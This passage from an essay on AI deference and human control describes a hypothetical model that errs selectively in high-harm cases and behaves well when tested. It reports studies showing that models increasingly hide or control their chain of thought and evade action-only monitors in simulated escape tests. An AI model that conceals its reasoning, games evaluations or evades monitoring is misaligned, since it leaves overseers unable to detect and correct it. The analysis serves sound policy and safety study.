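Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions. Ten of them would each do 1,000 units of harm if wrong, and the other 9,990 would each do one unit. A random fault that affects 0.1% of decisions causes about 20 units of harm on average. A model that decides wrongly only in the ten high-harm cases, because those are the ones that affect its goal, has the same error rate but causes 10,000 units. Inspectors who checked 1,000 decisions at random would have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. A model that could tell when it was being tested might also behave well in every test.

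As a safeguard, developers have relied partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Often a second AI model reads it. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that this safeguard is weakening. Newer models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what the reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where models were told to escape from a weak simulated enclosure, recent models more often than earlier ones got past a monitor that saw only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute expected.

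OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It found that better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and that later reinforcement learning can make the model better at controlling its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

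These findings mean that people would be less likely to notice a model that pursued hidden goals, though they don't establish that today's models usually do so. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders wrote in a letter to the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. The concern applies much less to a system like IDx-DR, which can only sort photographs and has no way to carry out a plan.

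### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was most concerned about AI that improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which is a diplomatic aim and not yet a law. The compact would have four parts. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

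If "control" means that a person must be able to reverse every decision as it happens, the principle rules out most strong deference rules. The same requirement for simpler automation would let a train driver release automatic brakes while heading towards a red signal. But people can also control a machine by deciding what it may do, watching the results and withdrawing its authority. On that reading, a legislature keeps control when it requires clinics to refer patients flagged by IDx-DR, even though the receptionist booking the appointment cannot overrule the referral.

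People must be able to withdraw a rule of deference in practice as well as in law, and a hospital that had lost its last experienced diagnosticians could not easily switch off its AI. Withdrawal must also be fast enough. A rule for automatic blocking needs someone on duty who can suspend it within minutes, because a parliamentary vote would take too long. People also need evidence that the machine has not influenced, because if a model could conceal its reasons or affect the reports on its own performance, legislators might never learn that they should withdraw a rule, even if they kept the legal power to do so.

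Weak monitoring is a problem for Burnham's policy as well, because someone who cannot tell what a model is doing has little control over it, even with a stop button. This counts against giving such a model wide authority in any form. Narrow rules, like those that suit eye screening or patching office computers, fit his principle much better.

The table scores the four uses on the six features, which do not carry equal weight. A safe fallback can make up for an uncertain outcome, but a fast system still needs checks.

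| Feature | Medicine | Cyber defence | Choosing targets in war | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Yes for patching, partly for blocking | No | No |
| Measurable outcome | Yes for eye screening, partly for renewals | Partly, because outages are visible but prevented attacks are not | Partly, and often too late | Only for some tasks |
| Stable version | Yes for eye screening, no for renewals | No, because defences change with the attacks | Not publicly known | Rarely |
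| Independent checks | Yes for eye screening, partly for renewals | Partly, through staged release | Weak | Weak and getting harder |
| Safe fallback | Yes, a doctor | Yes for office computers, often not for critical equipment | Usually, by holding fire | Depends on the task |
| Too little time for a person | No | Often | Rarely for buildings, yes for incoming missiles | Depends on the task |
| Strongest rule the evidence supports | Refer every patient the eye system flags | Automatic patching in stages, with exemptions | Block doubtful strikes until an officer verifies them | No general duty to defer |
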